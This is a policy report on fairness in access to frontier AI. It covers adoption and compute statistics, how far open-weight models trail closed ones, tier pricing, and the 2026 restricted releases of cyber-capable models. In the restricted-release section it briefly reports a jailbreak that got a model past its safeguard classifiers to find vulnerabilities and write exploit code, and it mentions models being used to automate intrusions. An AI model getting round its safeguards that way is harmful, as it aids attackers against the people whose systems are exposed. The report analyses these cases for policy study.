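# Fairness in access to frontier AI: developers, states and the public

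## What access to frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. A few companies build it. Governments regulate it, buy it and compete over it, and most other people use it, if at all, through a chatbot or other software with a model inside. Fairness in access to frontier AI is the question of how these groups should share the systems, the computing power behind them and the power to set their rules. The hard cases are policies that would give everyone more but give some people much more than others. Judging these policies requires a definition of access, because a student with a free chatbot account and a bank that runs ten thousand copies of a stronger model overnight both have access to AI.

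This report compares developers (the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic), states, and the public (individuals as well as ordinary firms, universities and charities). These groups have unequal amounts of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that is used to train and run AI models. They also differ in how much they can use the models and in governance influence, meaning a real say in the rules, standards and decisions that determine how companies build AI and who may use it.

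A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, a United Nations assessment from July 2026, describes countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services. Their people can use AI, but they may have little practical control over its safeguards or how well it suits local conditions. A few private firms dominate frontier development and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release internally.

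### Building a model and running one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, so today's frontier models will be ordinary before long. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and analyse a spreadsheet, whereas older AI programs each did a single job.

Developers train such a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, code and images. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

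Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. The model's weights are held in the memory of a set of chips, which compute an answer when a user sends a question. Training is expensive, but most of that money is spent before anyone uses the model, while inference costs something every time. Many current models also "reason", producing long intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but takes more compute per question. How well a model performs therefore depends partly on how much compute its user can pay for.

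There are a few forms of access to a frontier AI model. The company that built the model has the weights and decides what happens to them. It can reserve the model for its own staff. It can also sell hosted use, where the model stays on the provider's machines and customers reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. The provider maintains the chips and can monitor customers, cut off their access or change the model.

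The developer can instead publish the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts this as an advantage for national independence, since sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. But the developer also cannot see misuse or intervene to stop it. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and code private, so users can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it.

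A model can pass through several of these stages quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October 2026. By 5 November, anyone could download its weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides inequality in AI agents into differences in availability, quality and quantity. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. The division works just as well for access to AI models in general.

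Availability has a formal layer, structural availability, and a practical one, accessibility. A system is structurally available to a person if someone offers it to them, the law permits it, and the infrastructure to run it exists. Accessibility depends on price, language, digital literacy and ease of use. A model can be structurally available but inaccessible, for example if a subscription costs a month's wages. Some people could use an agent but choose not to, for ethical or practical reasons, so Sharp and colleagues do not treat every difference in use as evidence of a barrier.

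Quality covers the model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools it can operate, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly on a help desk). A model can be strong in some respects and weak in others, so whether its users have "frontier quality" depends on what they want done. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed commercial rival, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

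Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Several agents can try different approaches to a problem at once, and some of the research Sharp and colleagues review finds that the gains from adding agents are larger on harder tasks. A group of weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent. But near-identical agents tend to duplicate one another's work, which can sharply reduce the returns from adding more, so the benefit is unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

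Because of pricing, two people can have the same access on one dimension and very different access on another. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The same Korean post lists Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Suppose two market researchers have accounts, and their typical job involves reading a million tokens and writing 200,000, which costs $4. The first researcher can spend $40 a month, enough for ten jobs. The second has an employer who pays $4,000, enough for a thousand. Availability and the model's intelligence are the same for both, but quantity differs a hundredfold. The second researcher could also switch to a version that runs two to three times faster at double the price and still get through 500 jobs, in which case their access would differ in quality as well.

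Sharp and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that agents differ from earlier technologies. First, agents allow delegation at scale, so someone with many of them is closer to a manager with a large staff than to a worker with a better tool. Second, agents can bargain and bid directly against other people's agents, so a contest between two people may depend on whose agent is better.

The first reason needs some qualification, because rich firms could always delegate work on a large scale by hiring more staff. Agents make this faster and cheaper, since a user can start a thousand copies and shut them down within hours. How far this will widen existing gaps is still mostly a matter of argument, and Sharp and colleagues describe scaled delegation and automated negotiation as largely unmeasured. They also suggest that agents could narrow gaps, for instance by filling in benefit claims for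 people who now give up on the paperwork.

### When a released model is still out of reach

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that releasing a component, such as a model's weights, determines only whether it is on offer. Whether anyone can use it depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces and licences) and utility (whether the system does something useful for a given user in their language). In the framework above, release supplies part of structural availability, and most of what the paper adds belongs under accessibility and quality.

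Hardware is the most obvious obstacle, because large open-weight models need more than home equipment. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues priced the chips for running DeepSeek v3, then among the best open-weight models, at a minimum of $256,000 for eight Nvidia H200s with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so they would not fit on those chips. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a page from a company that rents out chips, describes the model running on a single machine with eight newer chips, which have more memory. For the preceding version, which is the same size, Moonshot recommended 64 or more chips.

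A user without such a machine can rent one or pay a company that already runs the model. Most people who could never run open weights on their own get access to them this way, which brings back some of the dependence that downloading was supposed to remove. The dependence is milder, though, because any number of companies can host the same weights, and a customer dropped by one can go to another.

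A lack of skill can limit access as much as a lack of hardware. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, teachers who do not use AI most often cite a lack of knowledge and skills as the reason. An open-weight model released without an app or an API is far harder to use than a chatbot.

Access also depends on language. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes four barriers that face Bengali-speaking learners. Bengali is scarce on the web and therefore in training data, and many speakers have poor internet connections. The fourth barrier is a "tokenization penalty". The software that cuts text into tokens tends to break Bengali into more pieces than English, and the provider charges for each piece. If the first market researcher's language needed twice as many tokens, the $40 would buy five jobs a month instead of ten. Solatorio and colleagues documented the general pattern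 in 2024, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that swings in local currencies make it worse, because providers set prices in dollars.

Answers are also often poorer in underrepresented languages, even when everyone uses the same website. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a November 2026 brief by the UN panel, reports substantial performance gaps in many of these languages, and safety protections that are easier to get around in some of them.

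People can also benefit from AI without frontier access. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of preventable blindness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, according to the panel's November brief, countries can benefit from narrow systems like this one or from open models adapted with rented compute and local data. This seems right where the task is well defined and nobody is competing, but it is less reassuring for a bank whose attackers have a better model.

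### Why access is partly rivalrous

Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves less for others. Ordinary software and files of model weights are barely rivalrous, since another copy costs almost nothing to make. Running a model is rivalrous, however, because every answer takes chip time that could have gone to another user.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that having a large market may not guarantee a country's supply of frontier AI. Microsoft gained from nearly every additional customer because serving one cost it little. An AI developer short of chips, however, has to decide whom to serve, and a new customer may displace an existing one. Leicht expects this scarcity to add to the limits that developers and governments impose for security reasons, and the remaining supply to go to those who can pay most or whom the US government favours.

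The scarcity of chips shows up in prices. DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4.1 Flash model at busy hours as at quiet ones, according to figures in Huxiu's Chinese business report *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) (roughly, "Kimi wants everything, but its chips are limited"). Ordinary software, such as a word processor, isn't priced by time of day. The same report mentions Kimi users who hit their usage limit after a single 3D-modelling task.

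Access to frontier AI is partly rivalrous. Leicht goes too far in calling its provision "a zero-sum game". That is close to true when demand is high and a fixed number of chips are all in use. But some chips may be idle at night, and companies can build more data centres over a few years, as Leicht himself urges. Until new chips arrive, a government that promises everyone a certain amount of frontier use has to take that capacity from other users.

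Leicht argues that rising efficiency makes last year's capabilities cheap but not this year's best, which have been getting more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than its predecessor and costs a third less, but it is some way behind the leading models, so its price is broadly consistent with Leicht's account. People who can wait will get today's frontier capabilities at a low price, but by then those who can pay for the best will be using something newer.

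## How access is distributed today

The time people wait for a capability is only one measure of unequal access to AI. Others include how many people use AI in different countries and how much of the world's compute each company owns. Two measures of the same gap can move in opposite directions, so people looking at similar figures can disagree about whether access is becoming more equal.

### Four measures of a gap

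The most common measures are the absolute difference, the ratio, the lag and the share of the total. Microsoft's figures on AI use illustrate these measures. The company regularly estimates what percentage of people aged 15 to 64 in each country used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot. It starts with usage data from its own software and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

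In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. The Thai figures come from *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลก* (2026), by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์.

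| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Absolute difference | 18.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Ratio | 2.52 | 2.46 |

Over these three months, the absolute difference between the American and Thai rates grew, while the ratio of the American rate to the Thai rate shrank. Thailand's rate rose by 8% of its starting value and the American rate by 5%, but the American rate gained more percentage points because it started much higher. If both rates kept growing at this pace, the absolute difference would widen for about five years, by which time nearly every working-age American would be using AI.

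Both measures are valid. The absolute difference is closer to a count of the people left out, while the ratio shows whether the lagging country is growing faster in percentage terms.

The lag is the time between one group reaching a given AI capability, or level of use, and another group reaching it. Thailand's lag behind the United States is measured from the date when 13.4% of working-age Americans used generative AI, which is Thailand's rate. The United States reached that rate before Microsoft began publishing these estimates in 2025, so the lag is more than a year, but the estimates can't show how much more.

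A group's share of the world's AI users means little without its share of the population for comparison. Microsoft divides the world into the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and the Global South (roughly, the poorer ones). In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the North used generative AI, against 16.2% in the South and 18.8% worldwide. These figures imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. The South therefore has almost 70% of the world's AI users, even though people there are much less likely to use AI.

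### Who uses AI

The North–South series starts slightly earlier, with figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The first row covers six months and the others three, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
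| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

News coverage of these figures usually describes a widening divide, as in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The absolute difference is widening, but the ratio rose at the start of 2026 and has barely moved since. Rounding alone could explain its small fall in the second quarter. Poorer countries are adding users at nearly the same proportional rate as richer ones, so they are not catching up.

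Income does not fully explain the national rankings. The United Arab Emirates led in the second quarter with 73.3%, according to อินโฟเควสท์, up from the first-quarter figure of 70.1% given by IT之家. Singapore followed with 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st. South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 40.6% in three months.

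Microsoft attributes the recent growth in AI use in Asia partly to models getting better at Asian languages, and lists South Korea, Thailand and Japan as the countries that moved most in the first quarter. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. These are correlations, but they fit the language barriers described in the previous section. If language is a cause, developers can narrow part of the gap themselves by training models better on neglected languages.

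Other barriers are outside developers' control. According to the same early edition, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI (electricity, an internet connection and computing). The gap in use widens sharply among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI.

The UN's scientific panel on AI found in its July 2026 assessment that adoption was growing unevenly across the world (covered in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026).

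Microsoft's measure counts how many people use AI but not how much they use it, which is a serious limitation. Someone who asks a free chatbot one question during the quarter counts the same as someone who runs a hundred agents every day. The two market researchers in the previous section, whose access differed a hundredfold in quantity, would each count as one user. The series therefore provides a good deal of information about whether people can get AI at all, but almost none about the quality or quantity of their access. Gaps in either could be widening quickly without changing Microsoft's figures. The estimates are also probably less reliable where people reach AI mainly through phones, since Microsoft's software is less common there.

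### How far open-weight models trail

Quality is easier to measure for models than for users, because researchers can give the same tests to every publicly available model. They usually measure how far the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one, which people can use only through its developer or a cloud company. This lag is roughly how long the rest of the world waits before it can run a model with a given capability on its own terms, provided it has the hardware.

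*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It takes each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

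This kind of lag falls when a better open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next one. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown since because no better open-weight model has come out. A single reading can therefore mislead, and it is fairer to compare models on the day of their release. Raschka found release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

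The lag is longer for users who want an American model, for instance because their employer does not allow Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a different index and averaged over time, which smooths out the sawtooth. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 index points behind. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The lag has probably grown a little, but one month is a small change for a measure this sensitive to how it is calculated.

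Epoch's rule favors open-weight models. Test scores are noisy, so the researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

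The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests, which Epoch gives as one reason its own estimate may be too low. The longer figure is probably the better guide for tasks that resemble no well-known test.

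The lag also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months before, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The length of the lag doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a user's purpose, and a model six months behind can still be powerful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

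A lag can be converted into a ratio if we know how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) does this for the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Dividing the lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, which is about 74% longer.

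By the same formula, the gap can grow even if the lag stays constant. If closed models started doubling every three months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to 2.8. The difference in what people can do could then become much larger even if the lag shortened slightly.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, is more optimistic and estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because open-weight models have trailed by a few months since 2024 and no index described here shows the lag shrinking steadily. Mozilla has stronger evidence on price. In its September comparison, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price.

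All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind companies' internal models is longer, by an unknown amount.

### What paid tiers cost

Most people use a chatbot rather than choosing between open and closed models, and the quality and amount of service they get depend on whether they pay. At the end of 2025, OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and $200 for ChatGPT Pro, and offered a free version with tighter limits.

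*Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay from about that time by AI Governance for All, compares these prices with national incomes. It applies a UN standard for broadband, under which a service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average income per person. Plus cost $240 a year, so it was affordable where average income was at least $12,000. Pro cost $2,400, which required an average income of $120,000, and the essay finds no country with an average that high. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of Pro cost more than the average annual income.

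The essay concludes that only a handful of wealthy countries can afford Plus, which is too pessimistic. The World Bank classes more than eighty countries as high-income, all with incomes above $12,000 per person. The essay also ignores the free version, treating people who cannot afford a subscription as having no access. Its method is more useful for showing how much access to each paid tier depends on income. It estimates that within the United States, only the top fifth of earners could afford Pro, while the bottom tenth could not afford even Plus.

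Sharp and colleagues expect this pattern to continue for AI agents, with broad access to basic systems and lasting inequality in the most valuable uses. Companies can win users by offering basic agents cheaply, and they have a reason to charge much more for better planning, greater reliability or large numbers of agents. But a basic tier may be enough for many everyday tasks, because a better agent adds little if a cheap one can already, for example, fill in a form correctly.

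It is unclear whether the gap between free and paid users is widening. Finding out would require data on how many people in each country use each tier, and how well each tier does the same work over time. Microsoft's adoption figures don't separate free from paid use.

### Who has the compute

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The American share is several times larger than China's.

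Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running all this hardware would take over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

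Epoch's researchers have also traced where the chips went, using customs records. These records work well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacturing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

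China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power, because its chips are weaker on average, partly as a result of export controls. The two shares imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

The gap between the United States and everyone else is widening as a share of total compute, although everyone else is gaining compute too. Bogaart and colleagues also report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world adds 100 units of compute in one year, 72 of them in the United States, and 250 units the next year, 78% of them in the United States, the American addition rises from 72 to 195 and everyone else's from 28 to 55. The rest of the world gets nearly twice as much new compute as before, but its share falls from 28% to 22%, and the absolute difference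 more than triples, from 44 units to 140. This example is simplified, since 72% is an average over several years, but actual growth has roughly followed this pattern.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, including 3.8 million of the chips it designs itself, as Morris reported in the *Financial Times*. These are estimates, because companies do not publish full lists of their chips. For the Nvidia chips, Epoch AI took the share of revenue that Nvidia said came from its largest customers, used analysts' estimates to help divide it between the companies, and checked the results against each company's equipment spending.

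Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The 10% figure for China is compatible with this estimate because it comes from different data and describes where chips were delivered. A chip can be owned by a company in one country, located in a second and used by someone in a third.

Frontier AI developers don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading frontier developers, although their share is growing. In principle, others could therefore rent a lot of compute, but they have to bid against some of the richest companies in the world.

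Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute described this dependence in 2024, contrasting a "Compute North" with a "Compute South". As AI Governance for All summarises their argument, a few rich countries have the hardware needed to develop AI and other countries have to rent it, which gives the rich countries an unfair advantage in setting prices and rules. A country that rents its hardware may still have many AI users, and its adoption rate could even catch up with that of the United States while its share of compute kept falling.

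### Universities and public programmes

If the five large cloud companies own 71% of AI compute and Chinese companies about 5%, everyone else shares the remaining 24% or so. This group includes specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, governments, universities and small developers. Universities' share is especially hard to estimate because their researchers use a mix of campus machines, national supercomputers and rented cloud time, and estimates that track major chip buyers don't count universities separately.

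Several governments run programmes that give researchers and small companies access to compute, but the amount they provide is tiny compared with the commercial total. The IndiaAI Mission had about 38,000 chips available at subsidised prices in late 2025. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, which many are not, they would make up about a quarter of 1% of the world's AI compute. JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips, which AI projects share with climate science and other research. Since 2024, the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States has given researchers time on machines that government agencies and companies contribute.

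For a university group, the useful figures would be the hours awarded per project, the waiting time, and the number of applications turned down. Comparable data on these across countries would measure access better than the total number of chips in a programme, which does not show how much each applicant gets.

A small share of the world's compute can still be enough to train a useful model. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, so others can rebuild it. But a programme with a fraction of 1% of the world's compute cannot train models at the scale of the leading developers, so for frontier capabilities its users still depend on what those developers choose to sell or publish.

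## Withholding frontier models on security grounds

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all kept new models from people who were able and willing to pay for them, mainly because the models had become very good at breaking into computers. This practice, called restricted release, limits a new model to chosen users, permanently or for a time. It deliberately creates unequal access, so its fairness depends on whether the security argument is sound and who gets to apply it.

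### From Glasswing to the executive order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in) better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not put it on general sale. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

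OpenAI had already held a model back in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages, partly out of concern about disinformation. The British defence think tank RUSI recalls this release in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its own cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who proved their identity got models that refused fewer security requests, and those in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive. Anthropic had picked organisations, whereas OpenAI wanted to verify whoever applied. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it first released the most permissive model to a limited group of vetted users.

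On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and to choose those partners together with the government. A trusted partner is a company, body or country approved to use a model that others may not yet use.

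Under the order, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. Some accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before general release. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June, Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

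Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. (Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, dates the shutdown a day later, but Anthropic's own announcement is dated 12 June.)

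Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A narrower event prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

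Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France on the fourth day of the shutdown. Diplomats discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. They had not decided whether the partners would be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the potential of these technologies should be available to all countries. The summit ended with a promise of closer coordination but no agreed scheme.

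On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The German broadcaster DW mentions only "a small group of American cybersecurity firms", which seems too narrow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners, at the government's request.

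Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, but not everyone regained access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was still limited to the American organisations approved on 26 June, while the company worked with the government to add others, including foreign Glasswing partners.

| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | The public |
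| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations | The public |

### Unclear rules and a dispute with Britain

In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

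The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and the right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the largest companies had already read it, while most open-source developers had not. Outsiders also knew little about the trusted-partner programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

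Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute is a public body that tests frontier models, and the leading developers had been giving it early access voluntarily. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), a senior official wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

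The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access.

Anthropic now lets security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. It offers its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology, Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has vetted. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

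### How dangerous the capability is

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. The security argument for restricting its release is that defenders who get it first can repair the flaws before attackers start looking for them. People who wait for the model could then be safer than if everyone had received it on the same day. The argument has four premises: the capability is dangerous, defenders gain from a head start, the people choosing the users can tell defenders from attackers, and the restriction ends.

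The evidence for the first premise was strong in April. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

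The evidence in June was much weaker. The security case for withholding a model depends on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, and the Amazon jailbreak seems to have added very little. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

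Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on at least the first two.

RUSI objects that restricting the best closed models leaves much of the danger unaddressed, because a skilled operator with good supporting software can do a lot with an ordinary model. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI also worries that focusing on frontier models distracts from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing.

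But the Chinese operation also supports the case for caution, because a stronger model would let less skilled people do the same. RUSI's point about basic security is more persuasive, since finding obscure flaws does little to protect an organisation whose staff give away their passwords.

The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its vetting (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). This exemption is easier to defend while open models are far behind the frontier. But the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, which suggests that the exemption already covers, or soon will cover, models with serious offensive abilities.

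### What a head start is worth

Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But finding flaws improves security only once someone fixes them, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

Suppose a company finds 1,000 flaws in its software on the first day and can fix 100 a month. After a six-month head start, 400 flaws remain. A better model that finds 2,000 flaws would not help during those six months, because the company would still fix only 600. If the company doubles its repair team instead, it fixes all 1,000 flaws in five months. The value of a head start therefore depends heavily on how fast defenders can fix flaws, and adding engineers is much better than extending the restriction.

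The repairs also have to reach the people who use the software. Publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who is slow to install it. The June executive order at least recognises this problem. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and directed the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

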